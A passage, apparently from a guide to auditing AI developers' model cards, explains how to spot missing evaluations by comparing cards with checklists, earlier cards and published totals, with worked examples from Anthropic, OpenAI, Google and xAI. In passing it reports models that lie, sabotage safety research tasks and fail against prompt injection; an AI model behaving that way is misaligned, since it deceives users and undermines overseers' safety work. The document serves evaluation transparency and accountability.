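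Other gaps look easier to fix because a competitor had already reported the same kind of information. All three companies used some version of the Virology Capabilities Test, which consists of questions about problems with laboratory experiments. Google gave confidence intervals for its result but no human scores, while OpenAI and Anthropic gave human scores but no confidence intervals.

Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, so Reed and colleagues added published scores from human experts to Google's chart. The model beat the experts on three of the six tests and was plausibly level with them on the rest, although the experts had taken a harder version of the virology test. Readers of the original chart could not tell that the model was performing at about expert level.

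The choice of test version had a similar effect in OpenAI's o3 report. OpenAI used a version of a virology test in which the model picks one correct answer, and both o3 and the older o1 scored 59 per cent. After OpenAI published the report, SecureBio, which created the test, recommended requiring models to identify every correct answer. On that version, o3 scored 44 per cent and o1 scored 35. A reader with only OpenAI's scores would have concluded that o3 was no better at virology than o1.

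The study is of limited use for finding missing categories because it graded only tests that the companies had reported. If a company had run another biology test and never mentioned it, the company's scores would have been the same.

### Social impact reporting across 186 releases

Checking a report against a list of subjects can expose that kind of gap. In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) looked for seven subjects: bias, sensitive content, unequal performance across groups, environmental impact, privacy, financial costs, and the labour of data workers and content moderators. They searched 186 reports that developers published at model release and 183 later sources, mostly by independent researchers. They scored each source on each subject, giving 0 for no evaluation, 1 for a vague mention, 2 for a concrete result with little explanation, and 3 for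 a result with enough detail to understand it.

Developers' reports averaged 0.72 and third-party evaluations 2.62, but the two samples were chosen differently. The researchers found most third-party papers by searching for each subject, so those papers nearly always address it. Developers' reports were included because a model had been released, and they scored zero for every subject they skipped. The developers' average therefore reflects both how often they cover a subject and how well they do so, while the third-party average mainly reflects how thorough the studies are.

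Only 12 per cent of first-party reports covered data and moderation labour. Meta scored 3 on bias for OPT, Llama 1 and Llama 2 but only 1 for Llama 4. It still scored 3 on environmental costs for Llama 4. Across the industry, reporting on both bias and environmental costs declined.

Reuel and colleagues also interviewed people at companies and non-profits that develop models, and obtained some rare direct evidence about motives. One interviewee said of environmental costs that companies "don't want to make themselves look bad, so they just don't report anything". Another blamed the lack of reporting on a shortage of meaningful tests for most of the subjects. The interviews were anonymous and about the industry in general, so they cannot explain why a particular report scored zero.

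### What the Evaluation Cards percentages count

Several of the same researchers worked on *Evaluation Cards*, the 2026 survey that introduced the five levels of a score. Two of its headline percentages measure something narrower than how much developers hide, despite how they sound.

Reuel and colleagues found that 48,698 of 50,461 results (96.5 per cent), each a combination of model, benchmark and metric, lacked at least one field needed to rerun the test. For most tests, they looked for just two fields, the temperature (which controls how random the model's choice of words is) and the maximum length of its output. For tests of agents, they also looked for a plan and limits for the evaluation. The maximum length was missing from 95.6 per cent of results and the temperature from 93.9 per cent.

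A missing temperature setting makes a result harder to reproduce, but it does not show whether the developer left out a bad score. Having both settings would not guarantee a successful rerun either, since the check ignores hardware and random seeds. The 96.5 per cent also includes results from leaderboards and independent testers. Developers and outsiders can be compared directly on the survey's 180 pairs of model and benchmark that both reported. For these pairs, developers' records contained none of the basic fields, while outsiders' records contained 16.6 per cent of them on average.

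The second percentage, 10.7 per cent, is the median completeness of benchmark documentation, equivalent to 3 of the survey's 28 fields filled in. (These fields are unrelated to STREAM's 28 criteria.) Many of the fields come from an automatically generated description of the benchmark, and only 211 of the 635 benchmarks had one. Of the benchmarks with results for GPT-5, those with a description scored 93 per cent and the rest 11 per cent. The median benchmark almost certainly lacks a description, so the figure partly reflects how many descriptions have been generated so far. The benchmark's creators may have documented it well in a paper that nobody has yet processed. Two fields, including the link to a preregistration, were blank for every benchmark.

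A benchmark can also do well on one measure and badly on the other. MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, has 26 of the 28 documentation fields filled in, but 98 per cent of the results on it lack a temperature or a maximum length. Since both measures start from published results, neither can detect a test that a developer ran but did not report.

### Results before and after safeguards

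A card can include a test but leave out one of the two results readers need. Developers add safeguards to a model, such as refusal training and filters that block harmful requests, and they can test it with or without these. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) argued in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* that cards should give both results. A test without safeguards estimates what someone could do with the model after stealing it or finding a way round its refusals, while a test with safeguards shows how well they work. If a card gives only the result with safeguards, readers can't tell whether a low score on a weapons test means that the model lacks the knowledge or that it refused to answer.

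Developers often train a model to refuse while they train it to do everything else, so an earlier version without safeguards may not exist. Bowen and colleagues say that developers should in that case build a "helpful-only" version for testing. Their comparison of developers, updated in *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (2025), now covers an earlier generation of models.

| Developer and model | Without safeguards | With safeguards |
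|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, o1 | Reported | Reported |
| Anthropic, Claude 3 and 3.5 | Reported, using a "low-refusal" version that Anthropic did not define | Not reported |
| Google, Gemini 1.5 | Not reported | Reported with little detail |
| Meta, Llama 3.1 | One sentence on weapons risks, without saying which version Meta tested | As left |
| Alibaba, Qwen 2.5 | Not reported | Basic results only |
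| DeepSeek, R1 | Not reported | Not reported |

They also ran a small experiment to show what a single result can leave out. They asked four models chemistry questions that were harmless enough for the models to answer, then rewrote the questions as requests that someone building a chemical weapon might make. GPT-4o and o1 both answered 70 to 75 per cent of the original questions correctly, but GPT-4o complied with about half the dangerous requests and o1 with fewer than 15 per cent.

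Some later cards give results both with and without safeguards. For its *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025), xAI tested dangerous capabilities with safeguards removed, then tested refusals and filters separately. Without safeguards, the model scored 87 per cent on the biology part of WMDP, a multiple-choice test of knowledge relevant to weapons, compared with 61 per cent for human experts. The filter missed 3 per cent of requests for restricted biological knowledge, and 20 per cent when testers added a prompt injection. A 2026 Grok card has chapters called "Cyber capabilities and safeguards" and "Biological and chemical capabilities and safeguards". A reader checking cards like these should give each dangerous-capability test two marks, one for results with safeguards and one for results without.

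### The AI Index table, and its mistakes

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey of the field, contains probably the best-known check of this kind. One table shows which of nine capability benchmarks developers reported for seven leading models. A second does the same for nine benchmarks of safety and responsible AI, including BBQ for bias, Cybench for hacking and SimpleQA for factual accuracy. The totals reported were as follows.

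| Model | Capability benchmarks, of 9 | Responsible AI benchmarks, of 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8 | 3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 8 | 1 |
| Gemini 3 | 8 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 6 | 0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 3 | 0 |
| Mistral 3 Large | 3 | 1 |
| Grok 4.1 | 0 | 0 |
| All seven | 36 of 63 | 5 of 63 |

Stanford HAI cautions that the empty cells do not necessarily mean developers are ignoring safety. Companies run many internal tests but rarely disclose results on a common set of benchmarks. The table is therefore good evidence that outsiders cannot easily compare models on safety, but much weaker evidence of how much safety testing a company does.

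Some of the empty cells are also wrong. xAI published Grok 4.1 results on three of the nine responsible AI benchmarks: WMDP, Cybench and MakeMeSay, a test of manipulation. Adding those three results would move Grok 4.1 from joint last to level with Claude Opus 4.5.

The capability table's blank for Gemini 3 on SimpleQA is harder to judge. Google's launch announcement, *A new era of intelligence with Gemini 3*, reports a score of 72.1 per cent on SimpleQA Verified, which a strict checker could reasonably treat as a different test. But the table puts MMLU, MMLU-Pro and MMMLU in one row, and matching SimpleQA as loosely would have given Google a tick. Whoever makes such a table should decide how to treat variants before filling it in, and apply the same rule to every row.

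The benchmarks' age also matters, because a company that switches to a harder test of the same risk loses a tick. The responsible AI benchmarks for which the Index gives dates come from 2021 to 2024, and developers have since retired or replaced many of their older tests.

The same company can look very different when checked against another list. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) used language models to score the documentation of 50 models, for less than $3 in total, against a list based partly on the EU's AI Act. xAI was among the highest scorers, with about 80 per cent. Scores on that list depend on documentation across a range of subjects, whereas scores on the Index depend on results on particular benchmarks. Automated checkers also have trouble matching sections of a document to items on a list. The study found 947 different section names in the documents it analysed, and usage information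 alone appeared under 97 of them.

### What a good score can hide

Checking a report against a list shows which topics it covers, which is easily mistaken for how candid it is about them. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) found that safety sections often consist of general warnings, such as that a model "may generate harmful content", without saying how anyone tested the model or where it failed. A checker who looked only for a safety section would mark it present. STREAM's minimum requirements and the 0-to-3 scale for social impact reduce this problem because they give vague mentions little or no credit.

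Even a precise figure can cover less than it appears to. xAI tests refusals with several thousand harmful requests in six languages. While preparing the Grok 4.1 model card, xAI discovered that the results in previous cards came from the English requests alone. Anyone checking those cards would have marked refusals as present, although the scores left out the other five languages. xAI disclosed and corrected the mistake, but the new card still combines all six languages in one rate, so readers could not detect a weakness in Arabic, for example.

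The same card shows why a checker should read the results as well as confirm that they were reported. The card reports that honesty training reduces how often the model lies, but its table gives a dishonesty rate of 49 per cent for Grok 4.1 in reasoning mode, up from 43 per cent for Grok 4. Both can be true, since the rate might have been higher without the training. A checklist that records only whether a result was reported would be marked the same way if the rate had halved.

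A total score can also hide omissions. *AI Transparency Atlas* gives its critical risk section 20 per cent of the marks, so a developer could omit that whole section, do everything else perfectly and still score 80 per cent. Deception, hallucination and child safety were among the subjects on which the 50 models lost the most marks, but a developer's total would not show this. Long reports can have omissions too. The GPT-6 Astra card has no measurement of communication between coding agents, although it is 28,000 words long according to Free Systems' *Model Cards*, a website for comparing cards.

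An absent mark needs just as much care. Suppose Larch, the invented company from earlier, covers 39 of the 40 items on an outside list and omits only self-harm. It scores 97.5 per cent, but if it sells its model to schools, the missing item may matter more than the other 39. The gap also doesn't show that Larch ran a self-harm test and left it out of the report, because Larch never promised to follow that list and may never have seen it.

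Occasionally a developer's own wording shows that a report leaves out some evaluations. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* introduces its figures as results for "some of the internal safety evaluations" from the model's development. Readers can tell from this that Google ran other tests, but they would need a list from Google to know which ones.

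## Comparing a report with earlier reports and stated commitments

A developer has less excuse for omitting a category that its own earlier reports covered than for omitting one from an outside list it never agreed to follow. If a company published a score for its last model, readers have good reason to expect one for the new model, and the company plainly knows how to run the test. In a clinical trial registry, investigators record what they plan to report. Earlier reports are the closest substitute that readers of AI reports now have, but they are a weaker guide because they show only what the developer chose to report last time.

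### Where to find the earlier list

Most of the list of expected evaluations comes from the developer's previous system cards. Readers should use all of them, because comparing a new card with only the one before it will miss any test that the developer had already dropped by then.

A developer's safety framework can add to the list. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy requires the company to publish a discussion of the risks when it releases a model "significantly more capable" than those in its last risk report. Anthropic decided in April 2026 that Claude Mythos Preview met this condition, and the model's card contains the discussion. The developer decides whether a model meets the condition, which weakens this kind of commitment.

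In the Opus 4.5 card, Anthropic promised reports on the risk of sabotage (a model working against the people who run it) for certain later models. The Opus 4.6 card first described this promise as covering "all future models" more capable than Opus 4.5. Four days after its first corrections to the card, Anthropic changed the phrase to "all future frontier models", explaining that the new wording matched the original promise. Readers can check this against the Opus 4.5 card. The check matters because the word "frontier" determines whether a small model without a sabotage report counts as a gap. Anthropic published the promised report for Opus 4.6 on 10 February.

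Launch posts show which results a developer was proud of, and therefore which ones readers will look for next time. They are a poor source of unfavourable results. Anthropic's launch post, *Claude Opus 4.7*, quotes a customer who found the model's long-context performance the most consistent of any model the customer had tested, while the model's card showed a steep fall on one long-context test.

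Benchmark documentation is useful for finding subcategories. GraphWalks, for example, tests whether a model can trace connections through a very large network. It has two kinds of task, each with 100 problems at 256,000 tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads) and 100 at about a million. A full report would therefore give four scores, but the Mythos Preview card gives only two, one for each kind of task, averaged over both lengths.

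### Matching the tests and grading the gaps

With a list in hand, a reader can work through a new card as follows:

1. Look for each item throughout the card, including the appendices, by what it measures as well as by name. Developers rename tests, merge them and move them between chapters.
2. Mark the items that are still missing, and note whether a whole test has gone or only one of its subcategories.
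3. Look for a reason in the card, its changelog, the launch post and public statements by staff. Record the date of the reason as well as its content.
4. Check later cards, which sometimes contain the missing score.
5. Grade whatever remains unexplained.

The scale below adapts the idea behind ORBIT, a grading method for clinical trials, but its grades do not depend on an assumption about the missing result. A higher grade means the gap needs more explanation. Evidence about the missing result belongs in a separate note.

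| Grade | What the reader finds | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The result is available under another name, in another chapter or in a later card | DeepSearchQA for Mythos Preview |
| 1 | The card gives a reason that outsiders can check | AIME, a mathematics contest that Anthropic describes as saturated |
| 2 | The developer gives a reason, but only outside the card, or outsiders cannot check it | MRCR for Mythos Preview |
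| 3 | The reader finds no reason, and no sign that the developer ran the test on this model | Larch's self-harm test, judged from the card alone |
| 4 | The reader finds no reason, but does find evidence that the developer ran the test | Larch's self-harm test, after the engineer's remark |

Mythos Preview is a good case for trying the procedure because its card differs so much from the previous one. The capabilities chapter of the Opus 4.6 card has headings for 24 named tests, only 12 of which appear in the Mythos Preview contents list. Of those 12, CyberGym, a test of finding software vulnerabilities, moved to the cybersecurity chapter, and MMMU-Pro, a test with images, moved to a discussion of contamination. The 12 missing from the list include ARC-AGI, WebArena, a customer service test called τ2-bench, two finance tests and MRCR.

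Most of those gaps look less significant on closer inspection. Anthropic released Mythos Preview only to selected partners, for defensive cybersecurity work, and the capabilities chapter in its card was about half as long as the one for Opus 4.6. Five of the 12 tests have headings again in the Opus 4.8 card from May, and ARC-AGI is back in the July card for Opus 5. The Opus 4.8 card also gives Mythos Preview's missing score on DeepSearchQA, a test of exhaustive web research. The score was 94.4 per cent, higher than that of any of the three Opus models listed with it, so it would have been wrong to assume in April that the missing score was bad.

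A developer that replaces many tests makes each missing one less informative, as an invented calculation shows. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that a model did badly on some test. The developer drops 80 per cent of the tests that went badly and 50 per cent of those that went well. If the test is missing, the chance that the result was bad becomes:

(0.3 × 0.8) ÷ (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.5) ≈ 0.41

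The gap raises the estimate only from 30 to 41 per cent. If the developer normally left out just 5 per cent of its good results, the same gap would raise the estimate to 87 per cent. Nobody outside the company knows the true rates, but a reader can at least count how many tests are added or dropped between cards before treating one absence as significant.

The same procedure works on safety tests. The Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview cards each list two biological uplift trials, which are experiments that measure how much a model helps people with a task. The tables of contents for the Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 cards list only automated biological evaluations. In the Opus 5 card, Anthropic explains that it may skip expensive work such as uplift trials for models that "do not push the capability frontier", because the results would be unlikely to change its assessment of risk.

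Anthropic declared this reason, and the card contains some evidence for testing it. Anthropic found that Opus 5 did about as well as Mythos 5 on the automated chemical and biological tests, and slightly better on some, but it cites other evidence that Mythos 5 remains stronger in this field. A reader could accept that Mythos 5 is stronger and still think a model so close to the frontier was worth a trial.

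A change of framework may explain another gap. The Opus 4.6 card has a section on radiological and nuclear risks, but the risk chapters for Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 have headings only for chemical and biological ones. Mythos Preview was the first model that Anthropic assessed under the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, so a reader could check that policy for a reason. The change may also be smaller than the headings suggest, since Anthropic says that outside groups tested Mythos Preview on all four kinds of risk.

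### The case of the missing retrieval test

A reader can learn a lot from a sequence of reports, as the history of MRCR (multi-round coreference resolution) in Anthropic's 2026 cards shows. In this test, the model reads a very long conversation containing several nearly identical requests, such as for poems about the same subject, and then has to retrieve a particular answer, such as the second poem. Anthropic uses a version published by OpenAI, on its hardest setting, with eight similar items. The score measures how closely the model's text matches the right answer.

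In February, Anthropic reported that Opus 4.6 scored 91.9 per cent on prompts of between 128,000 and 256,000 tokens, and 78.3 per cent on prompts of roughly half a million to a million. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had scored 10.8 and 18.5 per cent. According to *Long Context Benchmarks* (2026), Anthropic promoted the result in its launch announcement as "a qualitative shift in how much context a model can actually use".

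The Mythos Preview card followed on 7 April. Its long-context section includes only GraphWalks, and Anthropic does not explain there why MRCR is missing, although it notes on the previous page that AIME is saturated.

Anthropic then brought MRCR back for Opus 4.7, with much worse results. Mowshowitz's *Opus 4.7 Part 2* reports a score of 59.2 per cent at the shorter length, compared with 79.3 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5.4. *I read all 232 pages of the Opus 4.7 system card* gives the score at the longer length as 32.2 per cent and adds that Anthropic openly acknowledged the older model's advantage on this kind of retrieval.

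Opus 4.7 scored almost 33 points below Opus 4.6, a fall too large to blame on ordinary differences between test runs. The Opus 4.6 card lists GPT-5.2's score on the shorter prompts as 63.9 per cent when measured by the independent site Context Arena and 70.0 per cent when reported by OpenAI. A change of tester can therefore move a score by six points, but both Opus figures came from Anthropic.

Mowshowitz thought the cause was that Opus 4.7 does not support the very large thinking budget Opus 4.6 had used. Opus 4.6 did score 91.9 per cent with a 64,000-token thinking budget, but it scored slightly higher, 93.0 per cent, with adaptive thinking, where the model decides how long to reason. The loss of a fixed budget therefore cannot be the whole explanation, although Opus 4.7 may choose to think for less time than Opus 4.6 did.

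When people asked about the result, Boris Cherny, an Anthropic employee, replied on X that the company had kept MRCR in the card "for scientific honesty" but was slowly phasing it out. He said that the test uses many distractors to trick the model, which is not how people use long documents, and that Anthropic cares more about applied work than about retrieving hidden items. He added that Anthropic had left MRCR out of the Mythos Preview card for these reasons, and that it would test future models with GraphWalks instead.

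The table shows scores on both tests for the Opus line and Mythos Preview. The GraphWalks scores are averages over the two prompt lengths. One column gives scores for finding every point at an exact distance from a starting point in the network, and the other gives scores for finding the points that lead directly to the starting point.

| Card (2026) | MRCR, 128k to 256k | MRCR, 524k to 1M | GraphWalks, distance | GraphWalks, parents |
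|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, February | 91.9% | 78.3% | 38.7% | 72.0% |
| Mythos Preview, 7 April | Absent | Absent | 80.0% | 97.7% |
| Opus 4.7, spring | 59.2% | 32.2% | 58.6% | 75.1% |
| Opus 4.8, 28 May | Absent | Absent | 77.0% | 91.3% |
| Opus 5, 24 July | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |

The main reason for suspicion is that scores fell on MRCR and rose on GraphWalks between Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic kept GraphWalks. GraphWalks is also harder for outsiders to repeat at full length. When Anthropic tested Opus 4.6, half of the GraphWalks problems exceeded the limit on what customers could send to the model. Some of the longest MRCR problems did too, but leaving them out changed the score by less than a point.

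Cherny's prediction did not hold for long either. The long-context section of the Opus 5 card contains only ProgramBench, in which the model rebuilds a program without seeing its source code. Anthropic calls it a strong measure of long-context coding that resembles practical use, which fits Cherny's preference for applied work. Anthropic does not explain in that section why it removed GraphWalks.

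Saturation would explain only part of the change. Opus 4.8 scored 99.3 per cent on the easier half of the parents task, but only 68.1 per cent on the longest distance problems. The Opus 4.8 card already included ProgramBench, as a coding test outside the long-context section. Its score does not show how performance changes with prompt length, so a reader of the Opus 5 card cannot tell whether the model gets worse between 256,000 tokens and a million.

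GraphWalks for Opus 5 therefore gets a provisional grade of 3, which would drop to 2 if Anthropic had explained the change in a launch post or another card. The Opus 5 card refers readers to the Fable 5 card for details of how Anthropic tested earlier models, so that card is a sensible place to look.

An independent result gives a little evidence about the missing MRCR score for Opus 4.8. In June, Uzar (2026) announced on behalf of Context Arena that the model, at maximum reasoning, had come second on a measure that combines scores for prompts of up to 128,000 tokens, so it is unlikely that Opus 4.8 was generally bad at this kind of retrieval. But Context Arena used Google DeepMind's version of MRCR, and its measure stops at the length where the shortest group in Anthropic's Opus 4.6 card begins. Opus 4.8 could therefore be excellent at 100,000 tokens and still have trouble at a million.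 A ranking also doesn't show how far a model is from a perfect score.

The sequence fits most of Cherny's account. Anthropic published the MRCR results in the Opus 4.7 card, where they were worst, though a company trying to hide bad scores would have left the test out. The Mythos Preview card omitted the test before the public knew scores had fallen, as one would expect if Anthropic already planned to phase it out.

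It also fits a less flattering account, in which Anthropic lost interest in MRCR because its newer models were no longer good at it. The similar requests that Cherny described as a trick were already part of the test in February, when Anthropic presented them as an advantage over simpler retrieval tests. He gave his explanation after the score had fallen. If Anthropic had announced the change in the Opus 4.6 card, when the score was a selling point, nobody could have attributed the decision to the later result.

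The public record also does not show whether Anthropic ran MRCR on Mythos Preview or Opus 4.8. Cherny said only that the Mythos Preview card did not include it. Both absences get a grade of 2, although the case for Opus 4.8 is somewhat better because the reason was public before its card appeared. We cannot tell from the dates what anyone at Anthropic intended in either case.

### Simula's comparison of successive cards

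Readers can use published comparisons for some of this work. The Centre for AI Security and Safety at Simula, a Norwegian research institute, compared Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google, and summarised the results in *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. The researchers assessed the documentation and did not test the models.

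They found that Anthropic had stopped disclosing certain details about contaminated training data, though it disclosed more about contamination than OpenAI or Google did. The comparison with Anthropic's own past disclosures is more useful for finding a missing category, because it identifies information that the company used to provide.

Two cards from earlier in the spring show how such details can go missing. Anthropic's card for Mythos Preview included a section on contamination that covered three groups of tests. It also estimated how much the model might have memorised from BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online. Without tools, and counting only short responses, the model got 15.1 per cent of the answers right.

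The Opus 4.8 card has no contamination section and refers readers to the Mythos Preview card for its method of screening software tests. Its BrowseComp section describes a better list of blocked websites but gives no estimate of memorisation. The card still includes the benchmark and its score, so comparing headings would not reveal that the estimate had been dropped.

Simula also objected to how the Fable 5 and Mythos 5 card presents bad news. Testing by the UK's AI Security Institute found that Mythos 5 was about seven times as likely as older versions to compromise safety research tasks. The model and its safeguards were also worse at blocking prompt injections, and the model handled self-harm risks less well than before. Anthropic reported all of this, but Simula thought it did so quietly, under a reassuring headline. Simula saw comparable declines in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5.

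These results are reported, but anyone who reads only the summary could miss them, and a list of expected categories compiled from summaries could leave them out. The list should include the details of each test and whether its score rose or fell. A self-harm score that worsened in June deserves particular attention in the next card.

Simula's other main finding is that several of Anthropic's strongest benchmark results depend on internal test software, large computing budgets or settings that the public cannot use. The researchers thought this was common across the industry. Even a complete series of scores across cards may therefore rest on tests that nobody outside the developer can repeat.

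### False alarms

Many apparent gaps come from renamed headings. The Opus 4.6 card has a section on "eating disorders" under user wellbeing. The Mythos Preview card uses the heading "disordered eating" instead. In the Opus 4.8 card, that heading is under mental health, and child safety has its own section. A reader who searched the later cards for "eating disorders" might conclude that Anthropic had dropped the topic, when it had only renamed the heading and reorganised the chapter.

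A slight change in a benchmark's name can mislead readers more than a completely new name. Anthropic reported a score of 83.4 per cent for Opus 4.8 on OSWorld-Verified, a test of operating a computer. Two months later, it reported 70.6 per cent for Opus 5 on OSWorld 2.0. The same table gives Opus 4.8 only 55.7 per cent on the newer version, so Opus 5 did better on the same test, although comparing 70.6 with 83.4 would suggest a decline.

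A label can also change its meaning while the test stays the same. Anthropic originally reported a GraphWalks "1M" distance score of 38.7 per cent for Opus 4.6, which combined two prompt lengths. In the Opus 4.8 card, it reported the two lengths separately, and the same model scored 16.3 per cent on the "1M subset". The model had not got worse, because it scored 61.1 per cent on the shorter problems and the average of the two scores is the original 38.7.

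Changes to how a test is run can shift an older model's score by more than the new model improves on it. Mowshowitz recorded an OSWorld score of 77.9 per cent for Opus 4.7. The Opus 4.8 card lists 82.8 per cent for the same model, and Anthropic explains in a footnote that it had fixed a fault in the screen-zoom tool and allowed longer responses. Comparing the original score with Opus 4.8's 83.4 per cent suggests an improvement of 5.5 points, but the difference under the new conditions was 0.6. Readers should therefore compare models within one card where possible, and use older cards mainly to find out which tests existed.

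Saturation is a good reason to retire a test, but a claim of saturation covers only the models the developer has already tested. In February, MRCR at the shorter length could have seemed nearly saturated, since Opus 4.6 scored 91.9 per cent. If Anthropic had retired it then, readers would never have seen the next Opus model score 59.2 per cent. Developers could guard against this with little effort by occasionally rerunning saturated tests and reporting only whether the score has fallen.

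### Changelogs and archived copies

The changelog for the Opus 4.6 card lists corrections made in the month after launch, most of them tiny. On 17 February, Anthropic lowered a score on Humanity's Last Exam, a broad test of expert knowledge, from 53.1 to 53.0 per cent after better screening found three more cases of cheating. On 6 March, it lowered the best single-agent BrowseComp score from 83.97 to 83.73 per cent for the same reason. These entries give the old and new figures, so readers can judge the change without finding the earlier version of the card.

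Other changelog entries are less informative. The day after the Mythos Preview card appeared, Anthropic corrected its account of what Eleos AI Research, an outside group that studies AI welfare, had found. Anthropic noted in the changelog that the new text reflects the latest version of the group's report but did not describe how the findings had changed, so a reader would need both versions of the card to find out.

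Archived copies are useful for that reason, and they can also reveal edits that a developer did not log. In the contents list of the Opus 4.6 card, Anthropic changed the name of the computer-use test from "OSWorld" in the original to "OSWorld-Verified" in the corrected copy, and it recorded the change in the changelog for 6 February. If an entire section had disappeared between two copies without a changelog entry, that would be much stronger evidence of a silent omission than a gap between the cards for two different models, because the developer would have had the result and published it before removing it.

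Anthropic added WebArena to the Opus 4.5 card after publication, so a list of evaluations made from the first version would omit it. WebArena has a heading in the Opus 4.6 card but none in the contents lists for Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 or Opus 5. Only someone who had updated the list would know to look for it in those later cards.

The simplest method is to download each card on the day it comes out, save a new copy whenever the changelog grows, and compare the two tables of contents with a diff program, all of which takes a few minutes. Holst's audit of trial registries found that the latest version of an entry can hide earlier changes, and the same can happen when a card is updated at the same web address.

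### Categories that a developer has never reported

Comparing a card with earlier ones cannot reveal a category that the developer has always left out. If Larch had never published a self-harm score, its third card would match its first two and would not be marked down, even if Larch had run the test every time and disliked every result. The comparison also cannot detect omissions by a new company with no earlier cards.

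Comparing a report with earlier ones is hardest on developers that used to be open. Simula could notice that Anthropic had stopped disclosing details about contamination because Anthropic had once disclosed them. A rival that had never disclosed them would pass the same check. If critics punish companies only for the tests they drop, a cautious company will learn to include less in its first report. It would be fairer to show how many categories each developer has ever reported next to the number it has dropped, and to use an outside list to find categories that no report has ever included.

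## Recovering a missing subcategory from totals and denominators

Comparing a card with earlier ones can show that a subcategory is missing, but not what the model scored on it. Sometimes a reader can calculate that score. If Larch, the invented company from earlier, had published the average over all six kinds of harm and the number of questions in each, alongside the five scores it kept, a reader could have calculated the self-harm score. Similar arithmetic can show that a developer scored fewer tasks than a benchmark contains.

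### Solving for the missing score

Suppose an overall score counts every task equally. Each subcategory then contributes its score multiplied by its number of tasks, and whatever the published subcategories do not account for must come from the missing one:

missing score = (N × overall − Σ nᵢsᵢ) / n_missing

N is the number of tasks in the whole benchmark, nᵢ and sᵢ are the number of tasks and the score for each published subcategory, and n_missing is the number of tasks in the missing subcategory. In this invented benchmark, the developer left out the score for D.

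| Subcategory | Tasks | Score | Tasks × score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 400 | 90.0 | 36,000 |
| B | 300 | 85.0 | 25,500 |
| C | 200 | 80.0 | 16,000 |
| D | 100 | Missing | 4,500 left over |
| Overall | 1,000 | 82.0 | 82,000 |

Dividing the 4,500 points by 100 tasks gives D a score of 45. The model fails more than half of these tasks, although its overall score is similar to the three published scores.

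The reader should also check that the overall score includes D. A, B and C alone average 86.1, so an overall score of 86.1 would suggest that the developer had left D out of the total as well. An overall score of 82.0 shows that something else lowered the average. If the developer says that the total covers all four subcategories, then it measured D, and the reader knows roughly how badly the model did on it, but not why the developer left it out.

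Rounding limits the precision. A printed 82.0 could be anything from 81.95 to 82.05, and in the worst case all the rounding errors push the answer the same way. If h is the most that rounding can change a printed score, the largest possible error is:

h × (2N / n_missing − 1)

If scores are rounded to one decimal, h is 0.05 and the error is at most 0.95 points. If they are rounded to whole points, h is 0.5 and the error can reach 9.5 points, so D lies between 35.5 and 54.5. Even that range is far below the other scores. The method works less well for small subcategories. If D had only 20 of the 1,000 tasks, whole-point rounding would allow an error of up to 49.5 points, which is too large for the estimate to be useful.

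Knowing that the number of tasks passed must be whole can narrow the range again. If the model attempts each task once and either passes or fails, 45 is the only possible number between 44.05 and 45.95. Averaging over several attempts weakens this check because it allows fractions of a task.

The formula also works on the GraphWalks distance scores for Opus 4.6, which cover two sets of equal size. It gives 2 × 38.7 − 16.3 = 61.1 per cent for the shorter set, which matches the score Anthropic published.

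### Two gaps, or a different kind of average

If the developer hides both C and D, the reader can calculate only their combined mean, which is 20,500 ÷ 300, or 68.3. C must score at least 52.5, because even a perfect D would supply only 10,000 of the 20,500 points. D must score at least 5, because a perfect C would supply 20,000. Either could be as high as 100, though not both. A developer could therefore disguise a bad result by omitting a harmless one as well.

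Some developers instead average the subcategory scores without regard to size. With k subcategories, the formula becomes:

missing score = k × overall − Σ sᵢ

The same published scores now put D at 4 × 82 − 255 = 73 instead of 45. Rounding matters less, with a maximum error of 0.35 points when scores are rounded to one decimal place and 3.5 points when they are rounded to whole numbers. If C and D were both hidden, their mean would be 76.5 and each would lie between 53 and 100.

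Before using either formula, a reader should find out which average the developer used. A complete column for an older model will often show this, since only one method may reproduce the printed total. In OpenAI's table of unrequested harm by GPT-6 Astra, for example, the seven rates without the confirmation policy have a plain average of 1.8 per cent, but the overall rate is 3.4 per cent. OpenAI evidently did not take a plain average, so a reader could not recover a deleted rate without the number of tests behind each row.

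### What an average would have hidden in the Fable 5.1 card

The card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 gives widely different scores for the categories in one set of tests. A simulated user tries to steer the model towards something harmful over a long conversation, and Anthropic reports the share of conversations in which the model behaved appropriately throughout. The scores below are for the model without a system prompt, the standing instructions that a product adds to each conversation.

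| Category | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking and surveillance | 96% | 73% | −23 |
| Biological weapons | 94% | 73% | −21 |
| Child safety | 88% | 84% | −4 |
| Election integrity | 88% | 90% | +2 |
| Suicide and self-harm | 58% | 60% | +2 |
| Plain average of these five | 84.8% | 76.0% | −8.8 |

Anthropic disclosed both large falls in a chart of scores by category, and said in the text that the model had got worse on surveillance, biological weapons and violent extremism. The average in the last row, which is not Anthropic's, would have suggested a moderate decline without showing that two categories accounted for nearly all of it. In a suite of 12 equally weighted categories where the other ten stayed the same, those two falls would have lowered the average by only 3.7 points. Anthropic also grades each category against a separate rubric and advises against comparing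 scores across categories, which is another reason to publish them separately.

If Anthropic had instead published an average of 76 and left out the surveillance score, a reader could have calculated it as 5 × 76 − 307 = 73. Because of rounding to whole points, the true score could be anywhere from 68.5 to 77.5, still a steep fall from 96.

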